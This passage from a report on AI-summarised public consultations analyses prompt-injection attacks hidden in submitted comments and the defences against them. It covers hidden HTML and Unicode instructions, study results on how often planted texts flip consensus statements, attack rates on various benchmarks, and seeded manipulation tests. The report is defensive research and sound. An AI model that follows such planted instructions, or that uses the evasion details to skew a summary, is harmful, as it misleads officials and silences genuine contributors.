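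The damage depends on what else the model processes at the same time. Suppose the pipeline extracts topics from the 1,000 comments in 25 batches of 40. A planted instruction that works can distort the topics the model extracts from the other 39 comments in its batch. If the model's notes on that batch repeat the instruction, it can also reach the step that merges the batches and distort the whole summary.

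### Text that readers cannot see

Some planted instructions are visible to anyone who opens the comment. Others are in parts of a submission that software passes to the model but does not show to people.

In *HTML comments are also summarized by AI*, a thread on the support forum of Discourse, a program for running online forums, a user reported that Discourse's AI summaries drew on HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers do not display. The user's example was a harmless sentence, but they suggested leaving such notes out because people reading the summary would not be able to see them.

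The maintainers declined to change the software. They doubted the extra processing was worthwhile and suggested that anyone bothered could tell the summariser to ignore the notes. Another user asked whether this left a hidden channel through which a malicious post could influence the summary. The reply was that models separate system text from user text for this reason, but that such influence was possible, especially with smaller and older models. The user answered that this separation only influences the model and is not a mechanism.

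The user's objection is sound. Telling a model to ignore hidden notes works only if the model follows that instruction over any in the notes, whereas deleting the notes first does not depend on the model. The thread is evidence that hidden text reached the summariser, but not that anyone exploited it, since nobody demonstrated an attack.

Instructions can also be hidden without HTML. Guardio, a security company, describes prompt injections that use invisible Unicode characters, which can also mislead detectors. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) cites a report that academics had hidden statements in their papers to manipulate reviews written by language models. The same method could be used against consultations that accept PDF attachments.

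An operator can remove most hidden text by keeping only what a person would see. For a web form, that means discarding code and invisible characters. For a PDF, software can turn each page into an image and read the words back from it, though this introduces mistakes on poor scans. Some languages need a few invisible characters, such as those that control how letters join in Persian, so the operator should keep them in comments in those languages.

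Removing hidden text does very little harm to genuine contributors, provided that the operator keeps the rest of the comment. Hidden text can be innocent, since text pasted from a word processor often carries formatting code. If somebody plants an instruction in a campaign's template letter, hundreds of real people may submit it without seeing it, and deleting their comments would silence them for something they did not do. It also makes sense to store the original submission, so that an auditor can look for comments whose visible and stored versions differ.

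### How planted instructions changed consensus statements

Removing hidden text leaves visible instructions in place. The most relevant test of these is in the third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's University of Toulouse thesis, which measures how often one planted text changes a model's account of what a small group thinks. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version of the study, with three models instead of seven, as the preprint *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*.

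The opinions came from a 2023 UK experiment by Tessler and colleagues. Groups of about five people wrote their views on a policy question, and a language model drafted a statement of their common ground. Gudiño-Rosero kept the 301 questions that began with "Should", such as whether companies should have to pay a living wage. He tested the attacks on 62 of them and used the other 239 to develop a defence.

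For each group he made copies in which one of 80 planted texts replaced one person's opinion. Half of the texts told the model to drop its task, and the other half made it look as though the model had already finished, then gave it a new task. Some promoted the policy and some attacked it. They took five rhetorical forms: direct commands, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements and false statistics.

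Seven small or inexpensive models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano, then wrote consensus statements from the original and altered groups. A classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing or ambiguous. The main measure was:

misalignment rate = share of pairs in which the altered group's statement got a different label from the original group's

The study counted only pairs in which the original statement had matched the group's majority. That left 35,521 pairs.

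| Original statement | Attack | Moved in the attack's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Supporting the policy | 79.2% |
| Disagreement | Supporting the policy | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Criticising the policy | 49.2% |
| Agreement | Criticising the policy | 35.3% |

Planted instructions changed every model's output more easily on ambiguous statements. Most of these statements come from groups that were evenly split or unsure, so the other opinions did little to counter the instruction. This is worrying for consultations, because officials most need an accurate summary when opinion is close.

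Some of these changes might have happened without an attack, because small models can give a different answer after any change to their input. But instability alone cannot explain the results for ambiguous statements, where the share moving to agreement and the share moving to disagreement add up to 128%. If the direction of the attack made no difference, the total could not exceed 100%.

The table may still overstate how often the models followed instructions, because a model could have counted the planted text as one more opinion. In a group with two people for, two against and one undecided, replacing the undecided person with a supporter would create a real majority in favor. The thesis suggests, but does not state explicitly, that supportive attacks replaced people who already agreed, which would rule this out. Replacing the planted text with an ordinary comment that takes the same position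 would show how much the instruction added.

Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible changed more statements than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. Many of the emotional and statistical texts also told the model what its statement should say, so the comparison is mostly between blunt instructions and instructions accompanied by an argument. It therefore does not establish that models resist persuasion but follow orders.

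For nearly all the models, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties changed more statements than attacks that favoured left-wing parties, most of which support Scottish or Welsh independence or a united Ireland. Gudiño-Rosero had a model infer each party's position from its 2024 manifesto. The test had only 62 questions, so the difference could reflect which policies it happened to include and is weak evidence of a general political bias.

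### A defence in three layers

Gudiño-Rosero built a defence for LLaMA 3.1 8B and measured the misalignment rate as he added each layer. In the first layer, a second model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, checks each opinion separately against written rules. The pipeline replaces each flagged opinion with a note that it has been deleted. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard flagged 99.3% of the planted texts and none of the genuine opinions.

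The second layer replaces each remaining opinion with a structured version. A classifier labels the person's position as agree, disagree or ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 Nano lists their reasons as bullet points. The model that writes the consensus statement doesn't receive the original wording, so an instruction that the detector missed is less likely to reach it intact.

For the third layer, he trained LLaMA to write down every participant's position, identify the majority position, and then draft the statement. The model wrote six versions for each training example. Versions received a higher reward if they used the required format, stayed close in meaning to the statement produced without an attack, and matched the majority position.

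He also tried a version in which the model received no extra training but could use a calculator to tally the positions.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and a calculator | 29.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to tally first | 20.2% |

These gains are useful, but the best version still gets one statement in five wrong. The gains from the first two layers may also be less reliable than they appear in the table. In the earlier version of the study, Gudiño and colleagues found that the detector and structured opinions together improved results inconsistently, and sometimes did worse than no defence when a group was almost evenly split.

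### Why deleting the attacks left most of the errors

The detector cut the misalignment rate from 57.9% to 47.7%. If the attacks it missed had been the only remaining problem, the rate would have fallen to about 0.4% (0.7% of 57.9%). Almost all of the remaining errors therefore occurred in groups from which the pipeline had already deleted the planted text.

The most likely reason is that LLaMA was already poor at reflecting the majority. In groups that had not been attacked, 63% of its statements did not match the majority position, compared with 60% for Apertus 8B and 56% for both GPT-4.1 Nano and the system that Tessler and colleagues used in the original experiment.

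LLaMA matched the majority only 37% of the time, about as often as picking one of the three labels at random would. The attack tests used only the cases a model had gotten right, and some of LLaMA's right answers were probably luck. Any change to the input, even deleting an attack, could turn a lucky answer into a wrong one.

Deleting an opinion can also change the right answer. If three people in a group of five support a policy and the pipeline deletes one supporter's opinion, the other four are tied. The study allowed for this by recalculating the majority among the remaining people, but a model that is bad at recognising ties will still fail.

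Gudiño-Rosero also tested two methods that make a model less likely to follow planted instructions but do not teach it to count. With these methods the misalignment rate was 46% to 47%, almost the same as with the detector. Because such different methods stopped at the same level, the remaining errors probably have little to do with the attacks. The calculator then removed another 12 points and the training removed 21, in both cases by making the model count explicitly.

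Even with all three layers in place, some errors were the opposite of what an attacker would want. When planted texts criticised a policy, 21.1% of the ambiguous statements moved to agreement.

Poor counting may not be the whole explanation. The original task was to find a consensus, which isn't the same as reporting what most people think. In Tessler and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, although more than half of the machine's statements did not match the majority. The trained model's instructions stated the majority rule and the original instructions did not, so some of the improvement in the table may come from the instructions rather than the training.

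To settle this, someone could delete one ordinary opinion from each unattacked group and measure how often the statement changed. If it changed about 48% of the time, the attacks would explain none of the errors that remained after detection.

### What the defence costs and leaves untested

The full defence also changed the label of about 15% of statements in groups without an attack. Some of these changes could be corrections, because the thesis does not say whether the comparison included statements the original model had mislabelled. If they are all errors, the defence prevents 37.7 errors for every 100 attacked groups and causes 15 for every 100 others, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 28% of groups contain an attack.

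Results for some groups can also be much worse than an average of 15% suggests. Without an attack, fewer than 20% of the statements changed for most kinds of group in the earlier version of the study, but more than half changed for groups with an average position of −0.5 (for example, three people against and one for).

The measurements don't capture the classifier's errors, because the same classifier labelled the opinions for the model and set the majority that the study treated as correct. If it mislabelled an opinion, the same error would affect both. The classifier agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 98% of the time. At that rate, about 8% of groups of four opinions would contain at least one wrong label.

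The detector's 99.3% was also measured on a narrow set of attacks. All were in readable English, and the researchers wrote them in advance without trying to get past this detector. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write texts to evade it. The study did not test attacks that look like computer code to a human reader.

The detector's rules could also flag genuine comments in a real consultation. They prohibited any mention of AI in an opinion, which suits a debate about the minimum wage, but many genuine comments in a consultation on AI regulation would mention it. An operator would need to rewrite the rules for each subject and have a person check flagged comments before removing anything.

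It is also unclear how the results apply to larger inputs. One planted text made up about a fifth of the input in this study, but would make up only a fortieth of a batch of 40 comments. The other 39 comments might make the model less likely to follow the planted instruction, but an instruction can work without appearing in most of the comments, so its effect may not shrink in proportion to its share of the input.

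### Counting in ordinary code

If much of the error comes from asking a language model to count, the operator can use ordinary software for the counting instead. The model reads one comment at a time and returns the commenter's position, chosen from a fixed list such as "for", "against", "mixed" and "unclear", and themes from a list that staff have approved. The software rejects any answer not on the lists and adds up the rest.

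A planted instruction can then affect only the label of the comment that contains it. Suppose an attacker adds 25 comments with working instructions to the 1,000 genuine ones in the invented consultation. If the model reads the comments in 25 batches, one planted comment in each could distort its account of every batch. If it reads them one at a time, the planted comments can at worst add 25 votes against the proposal, just as 25 ordinary fake comments would, raising opposition from 40% to 41.5% (425 of 1,025).

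Mistakes in reading individual comments matter much less in a large consultation than in a group of five. If the model misclassified 2% of the genuine comments, it would count 12 supporters as opponents and 8 opponents as supporters, and reported opposition would be 40.4% instead of 40%. Reading comments separately does not protect against a flood of fake ones, so the operator still has to check who sent each comment.

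In Gudiño-Rosero's results, the model with a calculator did worse than the trained one. This doesn't necessarily count against this design, because the model still had to enter the right numbers into the calculator and write a statement that matched the result. Splitting the job between two models, one to work out the position and one to write, did no better than the calculator. These results suggest that a correct count does not guarantee a correct paragraph. Software should therefore insert the percentages into the report, and a person should check that the surrounding text agrees with them.

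Some genuine comments are harder to understand when the model processes each one separately. For example, the forum reply "Exactly this" is unclear without the post it answers. The operator can include that post, but an instruction in a popular post could then affect the labels of all its replies. A fixed list of positions also loses the condition in comments such as "I'd support this if the buses ran later". The "mixed" label helps with these comments, as does reading a sample of them.

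The model that writes the summary still needs some comments in their original wording, and any text it reads could contain an instruction. Bullet points written by another model are safer than the original comments but not completely safe, because an instruction can survive the rewriting. The bullet points can also include reasons that nobody gave. If software picks 200 comments at random for the writing step, a person can read all of them first, which would be impossible with 100,000.

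The model also doesn't need tools such as web access, email or the ability to open other files. With these tools, a planted instruction could cause it to send respondents' names and addresses to an outsider. Without them, the worst the model can do is write a bad summary. Leaving the tools out doesn't disadvantage contributors, and staff can check facts in a separate step.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text in a model's input. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which controls where information from untrusted sources can flow, so that a planted instruction cannot trigger an action. This works well when the danger is an action such as sending an email, but it cannot stop comments from influencing a summary, because the summary has to depend on them.

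### How well newer models resist

The models in Gudiño-Rosero's study were small, and the leading models resist planted instructions much better on some tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the developer's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
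|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with a single attempt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of this kind. Anthropic reported these results about its own models, although an outside firm designed the Gray Swan test.

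Independent tests also found large differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates depended more on model family and training method than on capability.

*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, reported that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano, so an operator cannot assume that a newer or larger model is safer.

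How often attacks succeed also depends on the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 working in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. It also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A council that builds its own pipeline on the same model may not have the safeguards in the developer's browser product.

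None of these figures measures distortion in summaries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that attackers in Gray Swan's arena try to make a model leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make unintended payments. A summariser without tools cannot do most of these things. But a model that has learned to refuse a suspicious payment may still follow an instruction to stress one side of a debate, which can look harmless. Summaries could therefore be easier to manipulate than the benchmarks suggest.

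Other differences make a consultation harder to attack. Competitors in the public contest could see the whole conversation with the model and adjust their next attempt. Someone who submits a comment to a government usually sees nothing until the report comes out, so they cannot easily learn which instructions work.

Attackers can, however, submit many comments at once. If each planted comment had a 0.2% chance of working and the chances were independent, at least one of 1,000 would work about 86% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts on the same model tend to fail together. For example, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with about 3% if the attempts had been independent. But a single success could distort a whole batch if the model processes comments together, and would change only one label if it processes them separately.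 Operators therefore have good reason to process comments separately, even with the most resistant model.

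## Testing a summary for manipulation and reporting the result

To measure how much fake comments or planted instructions would change a particular summary, an operator can add artificial comments to a copy of the data and run the pipeline again. Published benchmarks cannot provide this measurement.

### Running a seeded test

The artificial comments in such a test are called seeds. The operator knows how many there are, which side they take and what reasons they give, and so can compare any effect on the summary with the seeds.

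The operator should first run the unchanged data through the pipeline several times to measure how much the summary changes by chance, because a language model can summarise the same comments differently on each run. Next, the operator should add seeds until they make up 1% of the dataset, run the whole pipeline several times with its usual defences on, and repeat this at 5%, 10% and 25%. The operator should use a fresh set of seeds for each run, because one set may be unusually easy to catch, and keep the list of seeds outside the data, where the pipeline cannot use it.

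The table shows what would happen if a pipeline treated every seed as a genuine comment against the proposal. It starts from the 1,000 genuine comments in the invented consultation and assumes the report contains 20 quotations.

| Seeds as a share of the data | Seeds added | Reported opposition | Expected seeds among 20 quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 40.6% | 0.2 |
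| 5% | 53 | 43.0% | 1 |
| 10% | 111 | 46.0% | 2 |
| 25% | 333 | 55.0% | 5 |

On a graph of reported opposition against the share of seeds, the clean runs form a horizontal band and the figures in the table form a rising line. If the seeded runs stay within the band, the defences worked against these seeds. If they follow the line, the pipeline counted the seeds as people. If they rise above it, the seeds had more influence than their number alone would give them, which could happen if they contained instructions that the model followed.

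A few runs at each level can be enough. If seeds had no effect, the chance that all five seeded runs would show higher opposition than any of five clean runs is 1 in 252.

The operator should plot the reasons and quotations in the same way. The operator can compare the lists of reasons in two reports by their Jaccard similarity, the measure used earlier to find near-duplicates, but somebody has to match reasons that the model worded differently. Two lists of ten with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. If two clean reports typically score 0.9, the seeds have probably changed the list. Combining quotations from several runs helps because, at 10% seeds, random selection would put four or more seeds among 20 quotations about 13% of the time.

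The operator should test paraphrases of one reason, polished comments and comments with instructions separately, to tell which kind caused a change. The operator should also seed each side in turn, because real data may already contain fakes. In the full set of 2,000 comments, where opposition is already 70%, raising the seeds to 25% would increase opposition only to 77.5% if the seeds opposed the proposal, but would cut it to 52.5% if they supported the proposal.

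A seeded test should also record how many comments from confirmed senders the defences remove. Otherwise, a filter that catches every seed by deleting every short comment would get a perfect score.

Faulty seeds can make a pipeline look safer than it is. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in Turkish and English for which a language model wrote false answers. A wrong length setting cut one model's answers to a few words, and nothing in the process reported the fault. Seeds cut short like this might never reach the summary, and the operator would wrongly credit the defences for stopping them.

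Ballı recommends making test items by applying fixed changes to a known text where possible, because software can then compare the two versions. When he introduced a similar fault into a small set made this way, the comparison caught every case. An operator could make some seeds by changing the position and one reason in a real comment, then check that nothing else had changed. These seeds would be less varied than an attacker's comments, so the test also needs generated seeds. A person should read a sample of the generated seeds before they are used.

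Gudiño-Rosero's injection experiment was a kind of seeded test, but it used groups of about five people. His results cannot show how seeding 10% of the comments would affect a consultation with 2,000 comments, so operators need to test their own pipelines.

### Removing one family at a time

A seeded test measures how the pipeline responds to comments the operator made. To measure the influence of suspect comments already in the data, the operator can remove them and run the pipeline again.

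Removing comments one at a time is a poor test of their influence when many are alike. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) gives the example of two documents with the same useful content and a third with none. Removing either useful document barely changes the summary, because the other remains, so both appear worthless. Similarly, a thousand paraphrases of one comment could together determine what the summary says, even if removing any one of them barely changes it.

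The operator should remove a whole near-duplicate family at once, run the pipeline several times, then put the family back and repeat with the next one. Removing any 100 opposing comments changes a simple count by the same amount, so changes in the summary's reasons and quotations are more informative than the change in the percentage. The operator can compare the results with those from removing the same number of randomly chosen comments from the same side.

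Other families can also mask the effect of removing one. Suppose the 1,000 generated comments form ten families of 100. Removing one family lowers reported opposition from 70% to only 68.4%, whereas removing all ten lowers it to 40%. If the comments in every family complain about cost, removing one family also leaves cost at the top of the list. The test should therefore also remove families together if they arrived at the same time, used the same addresses or gave the same unusual reason.

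Ye and Yoganarasimhan use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to divide credit among similar documents. It averages the change a document makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the documents. It gives each of the ten families 3 points, which add up to the full 30. But an exact calculation requires a summary of every combination of families, or about 1,000 summaries for ten families. Their faster method groups similar documents and divides each group's credit equally. They tested it on summaries of eight Amazon reviews at a time, so its accuracy on a large political consultation is unknown.

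### Measuring whether people recognise their views

A summary can pass these tests and still represent its contributors poorly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measures this by asking people whether a summary reflects what they think.

The researchers had five models write 750 summaries from the 3,000 opinions they had collected. They recruited 4,500 new people, 450 for each question. Each person wrote an opinion, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Each participant also compared the summary with another one.

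These raters had not contributed to the summaries, so a rater might give a low rating because nobody in the original group shared their view, even if the summary covered that group perfectly. In a consultation, the operator should ask a random sample of the contributors instead.

Asking people is slow, so the researchers trained the judge model, DeliberationJudge, to predict their ratings. They used 3,600 of the 4,500 responses for training and the rest for testing. Its correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings is modest, but the best general-purpose model they tried reached only about 0.20. DeliberationJudge was moderately good at ranking the five models by how well their summaries represented people. The rank correlation was 0.60, and a random ranking would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

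The researchers defined minority views in two ways. For questions about US tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives, they asked 1,000 people per question whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. DeliberationJudge scored the summaries as less representative of those who said yes, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study also used embeddings to find opinions unlike those around them. Across all ten questions, the summaries scored about 0.036 lower for these opinions than for the rest, while the difference for randomly chosen opinions was 0.001. The gap appeared for every model and equals about 0.3 points on the raters' five-point scale. Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority group were also in the other, so an operator who checks only for unusual wording will miss many people who feel that they are in a minority.

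The random comparison makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the summaries treated minorities unfairly. DeliberationJudge may give unusual opinions lower scores than people would, and it makes sense for a short summary to give more space to common views. Asking people with unusual opinions to rate the same summaries would help distinguish between these explanations.

The study also provides weaker evidence than its introduction suggests for the order effect mentioned earlier. The introduction lists order bias among the findings, but the detailed test, with two models and up to 1,000 comments, found no consistent effect of position.

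Fake comments can make a measure of representation misleading. Suppose everyone in the invented consultation rates a summary 5 if it says their side is the majority and 2 otherwise. Across all 2,000 comments, a false report of majority opposition averages 4.1 and a correct report of majority support averages 2.9. Among the 1,000 genuine commenters, the false report averages 3.2 and the correct one 3.8. The operator therefore has to deal with suspect comments before using such a score, or calculate it only from confirmed participants.

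An operator who uses a language model as the judge should run it several times. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1 judged whether summaries were consistent with their sources. Its balanced accuracy averaged 59.1% on single runs and 61.4% when the researchers took the majority of three. Guessing gives 50%, so the judge was still unreliable after this slight improvement.

Readability is a poor substitute for any of these checks, because a polished summary may have left out a lot. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human and machine judges both rated human-written summaries as more informative and faithful than those of five models. The models did better on coherence and conciseness, where several matched or slightly beat people.

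### Testing the links between claims and comments

Links from a summary to its source comments let readers check individual claims, but the links can be wrong or manipulated. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes splitting a summary into clauses and using a model to score how closely each comment matches each clause. The software then removes a clause's likely sources and regenerates the clause to test whether those comments influenced it.

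Zaghouani proposes testing whether the links are stable by adding near-duplicates or paraphrases to the comments and checking which three comments the software links most strongly to each clause. Fewer than 10% of these links should change when the meaning stays the same.

The paper describes a framework but reports no implementation, so it does not validate the test or show that 10% is a good limit. The limit also makes sense only as an average, because changing one of a single clause's three links is a 33% change. For a summary with 100 clauses and 300 links, the limit would allow fewer than 30 links to change.

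An operator should report the change for each theme as well as for the whole summary, because an average can hide a serious problem in one theme. If all three links changed for nine clauses and none changed for the other 91, the total would be 9% and the summary would pass, even if those nine were the only clauses about wheelchair access.

A change in the linked comments can also be harmless. If 50 people made the same point in similar words, the software might link a clause to any three of their comments. Counting changes between families of similar comments, instead of between individual comments, would avoid treating these swaps as errors. But if fake comments replaced genuine ones as the linked evidence, readers might wrongly dismiss a real concern once they learned about the fakes.

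The step that removes sources has the same weakness as removing one comment at a time, because near-duplicates left in the data can still produce the clause. Removing whole families of near-duplicates would help here too. Zaghouani estimates that this step adds 50–60% to the cost of tracing sources by similarity alone. For 5,000 participants, running the models for the whole system would cost about $80, and staff would need about four hours to review the results. These figures are estimates based on component costs, not measurements of a working system.

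### When nobody knows which side the fakes took

An operator may have good evidence that many comments are fake without knowing which side they support. In that case, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single corrected percentage.

Suppose the operator knows only that 1,000 of the 2,000 comments in the invented consultation are fake. The data contain 1,400 comments against the proposal and 600 for it. If f is the number of fake comments against, then:

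genuine opposition = (1,400 − f) / 1,000

If all 1,000 fakes oppose the proposal, there are 400 genuine opponents, or 40% of genuine commenters. If the fakes instead include all 600 supporting comments, the other 400 fakes oppose the proposal, and so do all 1,000 genuine commenters. Genuine opposition could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

For a reported share q and a fake share λ, the limits are:

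lowest = (q − λ) / (1 − λ), or 0 if this is negative

highest = q / (1 − λ), or 1 if this is greater than 1

According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski showed in 1995 that one can bound an average in this way as long as some of the data are sound. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies their approach to trials of two treatments, using contamination rates from experts or from checks on past experiments. A consultation operator could estimate the rate by contacting a random sample of senders.

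The range is wider if the suspect comments come from real people but misstate their views, as may happen when an AI tool adds arguments that its user did not choose. The operator then wants to know what all 2,000 people think. If 1,000 of the comments misstate their senders' views in unknown ways, true opposition could be from 20% to 100%.

Evidence about which side the fake comments take narrows the range. If at least 80% of the 1,000 fake comments oppose the proposal, then between 40% and 60% of the genuine comments oppose it. If at least 90% of the fake comments oppose it, the range for genuine comments is 40% to 50%, which rules out a majority against the proposal among them.

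The operator could estimate the direction from comments that other evidence has shown to be fake. If 97 of 100 such comments oppose the proposal, the true share among all the fakes is plausibly about 91% to 99%, which puts genuine opposition between roughly 41% and 49%. This works only if the 100 are typical of all the fakes. If an attacker submitted crude fakes on one side and careful ones on the other, the fakes that are easiest to confirm would give the wrong answer.

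Confirming that supporters are genuine also narrows the range. If the operator establishes that at least 550 of the 600 supporters are real, no more than 450 of the 1,000 genuine commenters can be opponents. Genuine opposition is then between 40% and 45%, regardless of what the fake comments look like.

When the number of fakes is also uncertain, the operator can report how many it would take to overturn the result. Economists call this a breakdown point, and *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with its first formal definition. If 70% of 2,000 comments oppose a proposal, genuine opinion would be tied if 800 of those opposing comments were fake. For a reported majority q, the fakes needed for a tie are a share 2q − 1 of all comments, which is 40% here and 10% for a majority of 55%. Readers can understand this figure even if they disagree about how many fakes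 there are.

The same limits apply to the reasons commenters give. If 60 of the 2,000 comments mention wheelchair access and 1,000 are fake, between 0% and 6% of genuine commenters raised it. Confirming that even a few of those 60 commenters are genuine would show that the concern is real.

### What to publish

Readers need to know how each decision about suspect comments changed the result. Suppose an operator removes 800 opposing comments because their records show routes through the form that no person could have taken. Another 200 belong to two near-duplicate families, and checks on the senders suggest that only 5% are genuine, so the operator counts them as ten voices. The report could include this table:

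| Comments counted | For | Against | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 received | 600 | 1,400 | 70.0% |
| After removing 800 for impossible form records | 600 | 600 | 50.0% |
| After also counting the 200 in two families as ten voices | 600 | 410 | 40.6% |

Removing the 800 comments produces a tie, and reducing the weight of the 200 produces the majority for the proposal, so the evidence about those 200 deserves particular scrutiny. A report that gave only the number removed, as the UK government's report on its vaping consultation did, would not show that the majority depends on the reduced weights.

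The report should also list the reasons under each set of rules, because changing the weights can remove a concern while barely changing the percentage. It should estimate how many genuine comments the operator removed by mistake. If a thorough check of 100 randomly chosen removed comments finds none from real senders, up to about 3% of the 800 removed comments, or 24, could still be genuine.

Each claim in the summary should link to the comments behind it and state how many comments support it, so that readers do not mistake three quotations for three commenters. Zaghouani wants participants to be able to search from a clause to its sources and from their own comment to the clauses it influenced. He also warns that detailed links may discourage people from speaking openly about sensitive subjects. An operator can use comment numbers instead of names and withhold texts that would identify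 someone, but should say how many it has withheld.

### A route of appeal

Commenters need a way to challenge both the exclusion of their comment and the summary's account of it. The operator can give each commenter a receipt number to look up whether their comment counted in full, at reduced weight or not at all. A person should review any appeal, accept several kinds of evidence that the sender is real, and finish before officials decide the matter under consultation.

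Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but mistakes can be common even when appeals are rare, because many people will never check their receipt and those with little time or confidence are probably the least likely to appeal. The operator still needs to check a random sample of the removed comments.

Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them and choose among alternative wordings. Each person would get at least three challenges per round, and members of small groups would get up to about five. Staff would aim to respond within four hours. In one of the paper's invented examples, this would help wheelchair users whose request for accessible vehicles became a vague promise of "inclusive design".

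Fake participants could abuse the same process. If each of 1,000 fake accounts used three challenges, staff would have 3,000 to review, and an attacker who divided the accounts into small groups would get more challenges. Zaghouani suggests that objections from 20% of active participants could force a review of the text, but half the accounts in the invented consultation are fake, so they could force a review on their own. The operator should therefore confirm that a person is real before acting on their challenge, but should not require them to have passed that check when they commented.

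### How much to reveal about the methods

Publishing the methods lets outsiders find mistakes, but it can also help attackers avoid the checks. If an operator announces that it investigates addresses with more than 20 comments, a careful attacker will send 19 from each.

Some defences lose little when attackers know about them. A random sample remains unpredictable even if everyone knows how the operator draws it, and ordinary code that counts fixed labels works the same if it is public. Timing limits, address limits and a detector's written rules are easier to evade once attackers know them.

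The best compromise is probably to publish the types of evidence, the number of comments affected by each, the error estimates and the results with and without exclusions. An independent auditor can inspect the exact limits and the original records in confidence. The operator can publish more after the consultation closes, although an attacker may use that information in the next one. Seeded test results need the same care, because an attacker can use a graph showing that a majority changes at 17% fake comments to work out roughly how many to send. There is no good reason to publish the seeds themselves.

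Secrecy also makes it easier for an operator to choose rules that favour the answer it wants. To guard against this, the operator can give the rules to the auditor before anyone sees how they affect each side, and record every later change and the reason for it. People whose comments might be excluded still need to know the general grounds for exclusion, or they cannot appeal effectively.

### Disclosure duties in the European Union

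Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required some published AI-written summaries to carry a label. A separate law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that that law left the substance of these transparency duties unchanged.

Organisations must disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) include politics and public administration among these matters, and give an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision as an example. A public AI-written summary of a consultation would very probably need disclosure, but an internal briefing for a minister would not, because the guidelines exclude documents that stay within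 an organisation.

The text needs no label if a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it and either people have reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. According to the European Commission, reviewers must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes checking facts. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system review the text is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

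The label must be clear to readers when they first see the text. An organisation that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum for EU institutions is €750,000. Summaries published before 2 August 2026 do not need a label, but those published since then do, even if they were generated earlier. The guidelines are the Commission's first interpretation of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice may read it differently.

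This duty covers AI-written text, so it does not clearly apply when AI has sorted and counted the comments but civil servants have written the report. That distinction makes little sense for readers worried about manipulation, because sorting errors can change the percentages even if a person writes the report carefully. The duty also does not require an operator to disclose how many comments it removed. A reviewer could probably satisfy the exception by checking a summary against 2,000 comments without learning that half of them were fake.

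AI companies must also add machine-readable marks to the text their systems generate. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this requirement already applies to systems placed on the market since 2 August, while older systems have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks may eventually help operators recognise some generated comments, but they have the same limits as the watermarks described earlier. Operators outside the EU need to check the rules in their own countries, and can adopt the fuller report described above before a law requires it.
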